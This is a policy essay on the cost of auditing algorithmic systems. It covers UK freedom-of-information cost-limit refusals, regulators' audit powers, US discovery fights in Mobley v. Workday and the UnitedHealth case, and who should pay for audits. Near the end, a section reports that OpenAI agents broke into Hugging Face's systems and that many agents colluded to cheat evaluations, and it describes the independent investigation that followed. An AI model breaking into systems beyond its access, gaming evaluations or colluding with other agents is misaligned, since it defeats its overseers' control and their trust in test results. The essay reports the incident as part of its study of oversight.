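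Lotz disputed the estimate, arguing that some of the tasks were unnecessary and the hours inflated. The tribunal didn't break down the 70 hours because it thought even a fraction of them would push the total over the limit. That is correct if all the earlier work counts. But the 70 hours included putting the code into a usable format and meeting security requirements, and neither is obviously one of the four permitted tasks.

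The tribunal also accepted that its questions had widened the request somewhat, though Lotz agreed that they captured what he wanted. Searching the project-tracking software took more than half of the time already spent. Without that search the total would have been 12.5 hours, so a request for the written selection criteria alone might have fallen under the limit. The DWP had found three likely documents, but it did not have to release them, and the tribunal did not order it to help Lotz write a narrower request.

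Part of the tribunal's reasoning is hard to follow. It said the information did not exist in a usable format, so the DWP would have to create it, which the Act does not require. But the DWP had used the code to choose claimants, so the code must have existed. Extracting it from a live system may be slow without amounting to creating information. Other tribunals don't have to follow the decision, and a requester with a lawyer might persuade one to examine this point more closely.

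### What happened to similar requests?

The DWP has used the same limit to refuse other people's requests about its systems. In April, the ICO (2026) ruled that the DWP could refuse a request for information on the algorithms it uses, and that it had given the requester adequate advice on narrowing the request. The previous December, the ICO (2025) allowed a cost-based refusal of a request about the General Matching Service, a DWP data-matching system, even though it found that the DWP had cited cost too late and given inadequate advice. The DWP had originally argued that disclosure would help criminals, then switched to cost during the ICO's investigation.

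The DWP has changed its reasons in other cases too. It told one person that it did not hold figures on the number of claimants of Access to Work, a scheme for disabled workers, whose social media had been checked. It later said that finding out whether it held them would cost too much, and the ICO (2025) agreed. It also denied holding the pages of the online claim form for Universal Credit, then told the ICO that supplying them would exceed the limit, and the ICO again agreed. A requester who has spent months answering one objection may therefore have to contest another about cost. These decisions all concern one department and people persistent enough to complain, so they don't show how often public bodies refuse questions about algorithms.

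Cost limits can also block questions about how politicians use AI. In 2025 someone asked for all records of UK ministers' conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. In its reply, *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that even finding out whether it held any would take more than 24 hours. It suggested naming a chatbot, a minister and a range of dates. A narrower request had recently succeeded when New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, by asking about his official use.

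Narrowing a question about an algorithm is harder than naming a minister. Lotz could not have known that three teams shared the work of selecting claimants or that one of them kept the criteria. The authority's advice matters more in such cases because only its staff know how the records are organised.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Reuben Kirkham, a computer scientist, believes that authorities often overestimate search times because they ignore faster ways to search. In *How long is a piece of string* (2018), he questioned whether search time should be used to measure burden at all. According to Computer Weekly's *Government bodies refuse FOI requests on basis of misleading database search times*, he examined 80 cases and found that in nearly all, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had accepted the authority's account without exploring other ways to search.

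One requester asked for records of incidents involving winter service vehicles. The authority said staff would need two minutes per document to check whether it mentioned one. Kirkham pointed out that a keyword search would do this quickly. At two minutes each, a council reaches its cost limit after 540 documents and a ministry after 720, so an authority that starts with a broad enough search term can almost always refuse.

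The ICO told Kirkham that finding some of its documents would take more than 21 hours. He proposed joining two sets of data in a spreadsheet and filtering the result. The ICO's head of digital and IT architecture accepted this was possible but said nobody on the staff could do it. The First-tier Tribunal sided with the ICO, holding that Kirkham's approach required the skills of a computer science academic and that the Act did not oblige the ICO to pay for outside expertise.

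Kirkham was a party to this dispute, so he is not a neutral judge. The tribunal also has a point, because an ordinary records officer can't be expected to do everything a specialist could. But joining two tables is a common office task, and it is worrying that the body that checks other authorities' estimates could not do it. The legal test is demanding enough in principle. In *Reuben Kirkham v Information Commissioner*, another case he brought, the Upper Tribunal judge said that the ICO and tribunals should be sceptical of estimates and ask follow-up questions. To do that well, they need someone who understands databases.

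Kirkham's methods came up again in Hussain's case, which involved no algorithm. Hussain had asked Bradford council for the highest weekly amount it paid anyone to care for a relative. The council did not routinely record whether carers and clients were related, so it said staff would have to spend 325 hours reading about 1,300 case records, at 15 minutes each. To stay within its limit, it would have had to check each record in under 50 seconds. The tribunal refused the appeal in May 2026, almost three years after the request.

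This case shows that section 12 can protect decisions by people just as well as decisions by software. The information was in free-text notes that nobody had organised for searching. A council that kept good logs of its model's decisions could answer a question like Hussain's more easily than Bradford could.

### Can a requester beat a cost-based refusal?

Some requesters have persuaded a tribunal to reduce a cost estimate. In 2021 Maya Esselmont challenged the Home Office over figures on immigration applications by victims of trafficking. The Home Office would have had to write a new query to extract the data from several databases, and the First-tier Tribunal let it count the time to design, write and test that query. The query had to run four times, and the Home Office had counted 45 minutes of staff time for each run, although the computer did the work. The tribunal allowed only 15 minutes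 per run for monitoring, which cut two hours from the estimate, and it allowed no time for formatting the results or writing notes. The original estimate had been only just over the limit, so the Home Office lost. A tribunal that examined the 70-hour estimate in Lotz's case this closely might have reduced it too, though probably not by enough to change the result.

The DWP has also lost a case about the cost limit. In July, a few days before the Lotz decision, the ICO (2026) ruled that the DWP could not use the limit to avoid saying whether it held certain information about claimants who die while it is assessing them for Universal Credit. The DWP had to reply again without relying on the limit.

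A requester who wins may still wait years for the information. In *Freedom of Information in the news*, the journalist Miller (2026) describes a February 2021 request about the "VIP lane", a fast track for companies that offered the government protective equipment during Covid. In February 2025 a tribunal rejected the argument that identifying the people who had recommended the companies would cost too much. Their names became public only in November 2026.

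The ICO is also getting slower. Local Government Lawyer reports that the share of complaints the ICO handled within six months fell from 98% to 69% in a year. But the regulator has used its formal powers more often, issuing eight enforcement notices in 2025/26 over backlogs that affected almost 2,500 requests.

### When the objection is secrecy instead

In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt asked the DWP for its data protection impact assessments of any AI or profiling in its fraud-detection unit. These assessments set out how an organisation will use people's data and what could go wrong. The DWP argued that disclosure would help criminals. It released redacted copies in February 2023 and further passages during a tribunal hearing in May 2024, after reconsidering what it needed to withhold. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal in March 2026, nearly four years after the request (*Jake Hurfurt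 v Information Commissioner & Anor*).

Although Hurfurt lost, he got much of what he had asked for, including most of the assessment covering a fraud-risk model for benefit advances. Asking for a specific kind of document helped. Only five documents fell within the request, and the DWP never claimed that finding them would be expensive.

Under the crime exemption, the DWP also had to justify what it withheld. The tribunal read the assessments, asked how each type of redacted information could help a fraudster, and weighed the risk against the public interest. It criticised the DWP for filling the assessments with material that did not belong there. The DWP cited two major fraud cases, but the tribunal noted that nothing suggested either gang had used information about the department's systems. It still concluded that the risk outweighed the benefit of disclosure, partly because most of the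 remaining redactions had little to do with AI or bias. The DWP would not have had to make any of these arguments if section 12 had applied.

In Elsbury v Information Commissioner (2025), Tom Elsbury wanted to know whether HMRC used AI when checking claims for research and development tax relief. HMRC first said that it held relevant information but would not release it, because this could hinder tax collection. It then refused to confirm whether it held any. In August 2025 the First-tier Tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it did. The tribunal was concerned that secrecy about AI would damage taxpayers' trust. That concern would have carried no weight if HMRC had refused under section 12, the cost limit.

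The DWP lost a similar argument over a list of the AI tools it planned to describe on a public register. It wanted to wait until each entry was ready, but in its *Decision notice* (2025), the ICO ordered it to release the list because some of the tools were already in use and the DWP had no date for publishing the rest. The list already existed, and the complainant had asked only for names. People with such a list can ask for documents about one tool, which is much less likely to exceed the limit than a request about all of a department's algorithms.

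### Do authorities need the limit?

Public authorities have good reasons to want a cost limit. They must answer people who need not give a reason for asking, and they get no extra money when requests rise. Without a limit, Hussain's single question would have occupied a full-time official for about nine weeks. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, reports that government departments received 46,545 requests in 2025, 21% more than the year before. He thinks AI is probably one of the causes.

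A chatbot can write a long request in seconds, and an official may need days to answer it. Staff have told the ICO that AI-written requests can be repetitive, hard to understand and wider in scope than others, according to its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. Miller reports an ICO poll in which about 12% of people said generative AI had prompted them to make a request. That figure is hard to take literally, because 12% of British adults would be more than six million people. An ICO director told MPs that he could not say definitively that AI was behind the rise in complaints.

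The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) covers 39 central government bodies. The table compares its latest figures with the Cabinet Office's figures for spring 2025 and spring 2024.

| Quarter | Requests | Refused on cost | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | 20,402 | 1,437 | 7% |
| April to June 2025 | 23,547 | about 2,350 | 10% |
| January to March 2026 | 20,592 | 2,196 | 11% |

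Cost refusals have therefore grown faster than requests. The growth in requests may be slowing. Total requests in early 2026 were 10% lower than a year earlier, mainly because the National Archives received far fewer, while requests to the main departments rose by only about 2%. None of these figures counts questions about algorithms separately.

On 18 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the government was considering a lower cost limit. mySociety's *The growing case to protect FOI* (2026) gives the reported reasons as rising requests, tight budgets and a possible concern about national security. mySociety, a charity that runs a website for making requests, opposes the idea. In an earlier post, mySociety (2026) argued that a lower limit would mostly affect journalists and researchers. It also doubted that the change would save much work, because refusing requests takes time too and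 councils already receive a comparable number of requests under a lower limit.

An older survey, *Investigative study*, gives this some support. It tracked requests to public bodies from December 2011 and found that the average request to central government took 6 hours and 10 minutes and cost £184 in staff time. At that price, the requests that departments received in 2025 would cost about £8.6 million, though wages have risen a lot since the survey. Cutting a ministry's limit from 24 hours to 18 would exclude slower requests, such as those that need three teams to search several systems, but would not affect an average one. The DWP's first two tasks in Lotz's case took exactly 18 hours.

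The head of the News Media Association told Press Gazette that a lower limit would reduce the pressure on authorities to modernise their records. This seems right, even though newspapers have an interest in easy requests, because an authority that can refuse requests needing more than 18 hours of work has less reason to buy a system that would find the answer in two.

Some critics of the plan, including the political blog Guido Fawkes in *Right to Know* (2026), part of its campaign against the change, also say that inflation has already eroded the limit. But the £25 hourly rate has been frozen too, so a ministry still has to spend up to 24 hours on a request. The government could cut the hours to 20 without changing the £600 limit by adopting the 2011 survey's figure of £30 an hour for the real cost of staff time.

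When a member of the House of Lords asked about the plan in April, the government neither confirmed nor denied it. The answer, the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information* (2026), says only that secondary legislation sets the limits and that Parliament would scrutinise any change. Ministers could therefore lower the limits through regulations, without a new Act. The limits were still 24 and 18 hours in late October, when Miller reported that a radiographers' union and a group of MPs and peers had asked the health secretary to lift them.

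### How do Spain and the United States compare?

In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency foundation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that electricity suppliers use to check who qualifies for a discounted bill. Civio had been asking since 2018. The government and the lower courts had objected on grounds of intellectual property and security, but the Supreme Court gave great weight to the public's interest in checking software that affects people's rights. Cost was not the main issue, but Spanish law lets an authority reject a request if it would first have to rework the information, so someone in Lotz's position might still lose there.

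The US Freedom of Information Act relies more on fees than on a cost ceiling. Federal agencies can charge commercial requesters for searching, reviewing and copying. Journalists and academic researchers pay only for copies after the first 100 pages, while most other requesters pay for those copies and for searching after the first two hours. An agency must reduce or waive the fee if disclosure would significantly improve public understanding of the government and is not mainly for the requester's commercial benefit. It can still reject a request that is too vague or unreasonably burdensome.

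Each US state has its own public-records law. Some of Brauneis and Goodman's requests under these laws failed because a government had kept no records, and a higher cost limit would not have helped with those.

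## Do regulators and courts get past the cost barrier?

A regulator can order the council to answer even if that takes a lot of work. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a supervisory authority can demand any information it needs, carry out a data protection audit, and enter premises to inspect the equipment. An organisation that denies it access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 58 has no equivalent of the 18-hour limit on freedom-of-information requests to British councils. Cost comes up only in a recital, which says that an authority's measures should be proportionate and avoid "superfluous costs". The ICO has similar powers under UK law and can compel an organisation to undergo an audit.

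The regulator still has to pay people to read the documents, test the system and defend the findings if the organisation appeals.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act gives regulators further powers over high-risk systems. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products against EU rules, get full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. To get source code, an authority must give reasons and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted the checks it could make with the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

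This order suits questions about fairness, because Goyal and colleagues found that auditors could estimate a gap between groups reasonably well from a model's outputs. But the authority has to pay for the testing before it can ask for the code. An authority with too few engineers may never get that far, and a provider could dispute whether the authority had tried everything else.

Article 77 of the EU AI Act covers bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. In the Act's original text, they can ask for any documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation doesn't show whether someone broke the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. An equality commission therefore doesn't need its own testing team, but it has to wait for the market surveillance authority to organise the test.

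EU lawmakers have also delayed the high-risk rules, as the Commission proposed in November 2025. The National Law Review reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

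Articles 74 and 77 are in a different chapter of the Act, so the authorities may already legally have these powers. But until December 2027, the Act doesn't require the provider of a hiring or benefits system to write the documentation the authorities would request. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. Under its 2024 text, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

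### How many systems could a regulator check?

In 2024 the ICO had roughly 1,000 staff. Its French counterpart, the CNIL, had roughly 300 and a budget of about €30 million. Both regulators deal with everything from data breaches to marketing calls, and probably few of their staff could test a model.

Suppose a regulator had ten specialists who each spent 1,600 hours a year on inspections. The European Commission's impact study assumed that an outside assessor would need 49 hours to check one system. At that rate, the team could check about 326 systems a year, or about 109 complex systems if those took three times as long. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, an American company that sells staff management and hiring tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Checking each organisation once would take the team 35 to 106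 years.

A sensible regulator would start with Workday, since one inspection of a shared model is useful for every customer. But the regulator couldn't tell from that inspection what happened to applicants at a particular employer, because customers switch on and configure the features themselves.

### What the ICO learned by asking

In January 2023 the ICO reported on its inquiry into algorithms in the welfare system, for which it consulted technology suppliers, the Department for Work and Pensions and 11 councils. According to Local Government Lawyer's *No evidence benefits claimants subjected to harms or financial detriment*, the ICO chose the councils through a risk assessment, seeking a geographical spread and the largest benefits workloads. It found no evidence that algorithms had harmed claimants or cost them money. Say (2023) reports in *ICO allays fears over algorithms in benefits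 claims* that a crucial factor was councils' use of simple algorithms to reduce paperwork, rather than machine learning to support decisions.

Much of this reassurance came from the organisations that built or used the systems. The ICO said it was "our understanding" that a person was meaningfully involved before any final decision on benefits, and that many suppliers had confirmed they did not use AI. It did not report comparing outcomes for different groups of claimants, so the inquiry could not show that the systems treated them alike. Discrimination is also possible with a simple algorithm and a human decision-maker. The Dutch student-finance agency had both when it discriminated against students with a migration background.

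A sample of 11 councils could also easily miss problems elsewhere. If one council in ten had a faulty system, a random sample of 11 would miss all of them 31% of the time (0.9¹¹), even if the ICO tested each system perfectly. Reducing that risk below 5% would take a sample of 29. The ICO had good reason to prefer councils with large workloads, since their mistakes affect the most people, but a small council with no technical staff might be more likely to buy a faulty system.

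The ICO looked more closely at recruitment software, auditing companies that develop or supply AI hiring tools, with their agreement, in 2023 and 2024. In November 2024 it published almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics. The audits could reveal what a tool was able to do, but not how a particular employer had used it or whom that employer had rejected.

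For its next project, *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers who volunteered to take part between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires. The work was, in the ICO's words, "voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation", so the ICO can't say how many applicants lost out or whether any tool was biased.

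The 2026 findings are more convincing than the 2023 ones, even though both rely heavily on what organisations told the ICO. Employers who volunteer to meet a regulator probably comply better than average, so a problem found among them is likely to be at least as common elsewhere. By contrast, a supplier has an interest in reporting that its own system is harmless. DLA Piper (2026) highlights the finding that many employers do not acknowledge making automated decisions. This finding concerns recruitment, not welfare, but it is a reason to be wary of the 2023 inquiry's understanding that a person was always meaningfully involved.

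Voluntary conversations are cheap and let a small team learn about a whole industry. Employers may also speak more openly when they don't expect a fine. But to find out whether the council's model was wrong about the woman, the ICO would have to use its powers to get the records and then pay someone to test them.

### How American courts weigh cost

In US federal courts, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Rule 26(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to what is "proportional to the needs of the case". The judge considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, and each side's resources and access to the information. The judge also asks how much the evidence would help resolve the case and whether the burden or expense of producing it outweighs the likely benefit.

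The company can legitimately object to the cost, but the judge has to weigh that objection against the fact that the company holds the evidence and the applicant doesn't. The side that has to produce evidence normally pays to produce it.

The amount in dispute strongly affects whether a judge will order a company to produce costly evidence. Suppose it would cost a company $100,000 to extract the data on how its model scored applicants. If one applicant had a claim worth $2,000, a judge would probably find that cost disproportionate. If 15,000 people with similar claims sued together, $30 million would be at stake and the data would cost less than $7 a person. Whether applicants can sue as a group may therefore determine whether anyone gets to check the model.

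### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and that they all rejected him, sometimes within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue "disparate impact", meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

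A disparate-impact claim usually depends on statistics, so Mobley and the other plaintiffs needed data. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dealt with their early requests but put off the main disputes until both sides had filed further arguments. It decided those disputes a year later, on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the second ruling in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

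| What the plaintiffs wanted | Workday's main objection | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Data showing which groups people belonged to in Workday's bias evaluations | No such data exists | Refused in May 2025 |
| Data from Workday's bias tests | Lawyers selected it in order to give legal advice | Refused in May 2026 |
| Data on applicants to Workday's customers | Workday doesn't own it, and releasing it might break privacy laws | Refused in May 2026 |
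| Workday's own filings on its workforce and its compliance as a federal contractor | They are irrelevant and burdensome to produce | Ordered Workday to produce them in May 2026 |

Maatman and colleagues mention burden in only one of these disputes, which Workday lost. The judge considered the filings relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. But the standard workforce form covers race and sex but not age, and it leaves out rejected applicants, so it can't replace the data that the court refused.

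The ruling on bias tests is based on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. Workday had mentioned its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege. The company can therefore tell people that it tests for bias while withholding the data from applicants who sue. Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing to preserve the privilege.

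This rule has a reasonable case behind it, since a company might stop looking for bias if it had to give every result to its opponents. But the rule can make the plaintiffs pay to repeat work that Workday has already done, and they also need data to repeat it.

The applicants' data caused a different problem. The judge held that Workday did not have "control" of its customers' data because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand, even though its contract lets it hand the data over under a court order. The plaintiffs then approached employers, some of whom told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to work together on a solution.

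This resembles the gap that SCHUFA's customers faced, where neither the credit agency nor the bank would explain a score. It can also be very expensive. According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs' declarations concern 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features. If getting data from each took 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, the total would be $896,000 before a statistician had looked at anything. (The hours and the rate are invented.)

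The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of their own difficulties. In January 2026, two days before their request to sue as a class was due, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California complained that they had done little of the necessary work. The court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) records that Workday had given them a customer list in October 2025, but they had not demanded data from any of those customers. They also seemed not to have opened whole volumes of documents for months, and they never filed the arguments the court had asked for in 2025.

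A court can force a company to produce documents, but someone on the other side has to read them. Lin thought the case might affect hundreds of millions of people, but their lawyers had apparently not committed enough staff to it. Lin questioned whether the lawyers intended "to invest the resources required" and suggested bringing in others.

The plaintiffs finally asked to sue as a class in September 2026. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up a separate group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Members of that group have to show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contained no ages.

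Workday's arguments may have merit. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each employer configures them and decides whom to reject. If that is true, one average for all employers could be misleading. But if the court requires applicants to prove their cases job by job, each will face a large bill for evidence to pursue a small claim. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

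### The UnitedHealth records

Plaintiffs have had more success against UnitedHealth, a large American insurer. The families of two deceased patients sued it in 2023, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off rehabilitation care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. A judge refused UnitedHealth's request to narrow discovery, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

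The plaintiffs later asked the court to force UnitedHealth to produce documents. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted their requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) says the order lets the plaintiffs investigate how the algorithm works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth must also identify the people involved in designing the algorithm.

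UnitedHealth then said it could not meet the 30 March deadline because of the volume and complexity of records covering nearly a decade. The judge gave it 30 more days, until 29 April, but still required it to hand over tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In May, at both sides' request, the court also reset the later deadlines for discovery and class certification, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

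One reason for the difference from Mobley's case may be that a UnitedHealth subsidiary developed nH Predict, so the insurer could hardly say that the design records belonged to an unrelated company. Those records may show why the developers built the tool as they did, but the plaintiffs' experts will still have to determine whether it wrongly denied anyone care.

### An investigation on agreed terms

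Outsiders sometimes negotiate access with the company they want to investigate, without a court order. This happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, which defines "critical safety incident" narrowly.

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had the right to redact what they wrote, but it agreed at the start that they could publish the general scope and conditions of their work. They say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important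 to their conclusions. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, ten times what Kapoor and Stroebl spent on testing AI agents. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, including their written reasoning, and spoke to OpenAI staff. Few outside auditors get comparable resources and access, and the investigators call the arrangement an excellent precedent.

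The limits on what they could examine were much tighter. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explains that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. Similar behaviour during training had begun in May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also left out the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to check it. A bigger budget would have let them analyse more transcripts, but they would have needed a new agreement with OpenAI to investigate whether its safeguards had worked.

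## Who should pay for the audit?

Whoever pays for an audit has a reason to keep it cheap, so a rule about who pays can also change how much the audit costs.

Suppose the council could spend £20,000 on good records for its rent-support model, including every score, a saved copy of each version and the software company's test results. An audit would then cost £30,000. Without the records, an auditor would have to reconstruct the cases and the audit would cost £100,000. (These figures are invented.)

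If the council pays for audits and expects *q* of them while it uses the model, it can expect to spend 20,000 + 30,000*q* pounds with records and 100,000*q* pounds without. Keeping records therefore saves the council money when *q* is above 20,000 / 70,000, or about 0.29. The table shows what the council would spend under three rules if it expected one audit.

| Rule | With records | Without records |
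|---|---|---|
| The council pays for the audit | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Someone else pays | £20,000 | £0 |
| The council pays, but may refuse an audit that would cost more than £50,000 | £50,000 | £0 |

When someone else pays for the audit, the council saves £20,000 by keeping no records, and whoever pays spends an extra £70,000. The third rule is worse because a council that keeps no records saves £50,000 and escapes the audit, while a council that keeps good records gets audited.

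Splitting the cost of audits weakens the council's incentive to keep records but does not remove it. If the council paid half of each audit, it would need to expect at least 0.57 audits for records to be worth keeping. If it expected exactly one audit, it would need to pay at least 29% of the bill for records to be worthwhile.

Making deployers pay also achieves little if audits almost never happen. By the earlier estimate, a regulator with ten specialists would need about 35 years to check each of Workday's customers once. An organisation that used the software for ten years could expect 0.28 audits, which on these figures is just too few to justify keeping the records. But records have other uses, such as answering complaints and finding errors, so a sensible council might keep them anyway.

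### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a general version of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply pay for it, even if they did nothing wrong. That party then has a reason to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

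The council can avoid the cost of missing logs most cheaply, because it can save each score as the model produces it. The woman who was refused help can't create that log afterwards, however much she spends. She didn't know she would need better records, so she had no reason to pay the council to keep them.

The software company is the cheapest avoider of some other audit costs, because it can keep old versions of its model and write up its tests far more easily than the council can recreate them. Some costs, such as the statistician's time, remain no matter how well both of them behave. Calabresi's idea therefore supports charging deployers for costs they could have prevented, but it does not show that they should pay for everything. Audits also differ from accidents because someone chooses to have them, and a person who pays nothing may ask for too many.

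### The deployer hires an auditor

In the simplest arrangement, the law requires an audit and the deployer pays for it. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues that governments should require audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under public oversight. It draws on financial auditing, in which companies pay their own auditors.

In one example, an insurer uses AI to set premiums and advertises the fairest rates possible. After customers complain, an auditor submits test applications and finds that people in some parts of town pay more. The insurer's records show that the model relies on old data from when those areas had more young drivers and more reported accidents. Customers could have discovered the high prices on their own, but they would have needed an auditor with access to the insurer's records to find the cause.

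The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. A company that expects an audit every year is well above the 0.29 threshold, so it has a good reason to keep records.

But the company can also reduce its bill by choosing a less demanding auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to go along. The AI Now Institute points out that the Digital Services Act sets a very broad standard, "systemic risks to fundamental rights", which leaves a lot of room to concentrate on the issues that threaten the company least. The accountancy firm Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods where the law did not specify any.

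### A regulator orders the audit and the firm pays

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has a way of limiting this problem. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can order a review of a firm by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. The FCA says it used this power 31 times in 2025/26. The firm appointed the expert in 26 cases and the FCA in the other five. The FCA must approve a firm's preferred expert, according to its *Skilled person reviews*.

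The 19 of these reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Three in the insurance sector were much cheaper. FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) lists one review of an intermediary at £257,940 and two of insurers at a combined £366,844, so the other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million. Most of the reviews had little to do with AI. Of the 31 ordered that year, 12 concerned financial crime and only one concerned technology and information management, so the figures are a poor guide to what an audit of the council's model would cost.

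The ICO now has a similar power. Under section 98 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it can require an organisation to arrange for an expert to report on a specified matter. The organisation nominates the expert, and the ICO either approves that person or appoints someone else. The organisation must pay the expert's fees and expenses, as the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) confirms. It must also give the expert any help they reasonably need, and the ICO can fine it if it does not. According to the law firm Magrath, the power has been in force since 5 February 2026.

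Making the deployer hire an expert could help a regulator that has few specialists of its own. Under the ICO's draft *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025), one reason to order a report is that a matter is too technically complex for the available staff. A deployer could then be required to hire an expert because of the complexity it might otherwise offer as an excuse.

Under the draft, the ICO would still weigh the price of a report, and the effect on the organisation, against the likely benefit. It would also consider whether the organisation's poor record-keeping had made the report necessary, and whether the organisation should have done the work anyway, for example by reviewing a new system. A council that had kept no logs would therefore find it harder to object to the cost. The FCA's *SUP 5.3 Policy on the use of skilled persons* contains much the same factors.

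The main weakness of this design is that the woman can't order a report herself; she can only complain to the ICO and hope it uses the power. The factsheet says the finished report goes to the ICO and the organisation, and doesn't mention the people affected. An organisation can also appeal against the notice, and unless the matter is urgent, it doesn't have to comply until the appeal is over.

Such orders are also rare. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so 31 reviews a year give the average firm almost no reason to prepare for one. But the FCA considers the quality of a firm's systems and records when it decides whether to order a review, so a firm with bad records is more likely to get one, which restores some of the incentive.

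### A levy pays for a shared auditor

Deployers could instead pay into a fund that hires the auditors. Deb Raji, who researches algorithmic accountability, has proposed an audit system that such a fund could support, although the proposal doesn't specify who would pay for the audits. As Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes it, people would report incidents to a national database, and their reports would help determine which systems to audit first. An oversight board would certify the auditors and set standards, and a regulator would get the auditors access to the data.

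In financial regulation, when the FCA investigates with its own staff or hires outside experts itself, it recovers the cost through its general fee scheme, so regulated firms as a whole share the bill. UK organisations that use personal data also pay an annual fee that helps fund the ICO.

A levy frees the auditor from depending on any one client for its income and lets it examine a popular model once on behalf of everyone who uses it. But a levy also spreads the cost of bad records across all deployers. If 400 councils each paid £5,000 a year, the levy would raise £2 million, enough for 20 audits at £100,000 each, or 66 at £30,000 each if every council kept good records. A council that spent £20,000 on its records would save the fund £70,000 when it was audited, but its own share of that saving would be only £175.

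The fund could fix this by charging a council extra if its missing records made the audit more expensive. In this example, a surcharge of £70,000 would give each council the same incentive it would have if it paid for its own audit. Someone would have to decide how much of the cost the council had caused, which is also the difficulty with changing the rules on refusal.

### Deployers can't use their own missing records as an excuse

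The law could keep cost as a ground for refusal but ignore any cost that the deployer should have prevented. If the audit costs £100,000 and good records would have reduced this to £30,000, the council could cite only £30,000 and so could not refuse under a £50,000 limit.

This would reverse British tribunals' approach to freedom-of-information requests. A council that had recorded applicants' ethnicity only on scanned forms would then be able to count just the hour the job would have taken with a proper table, not the 250 hours needed to read the forms.

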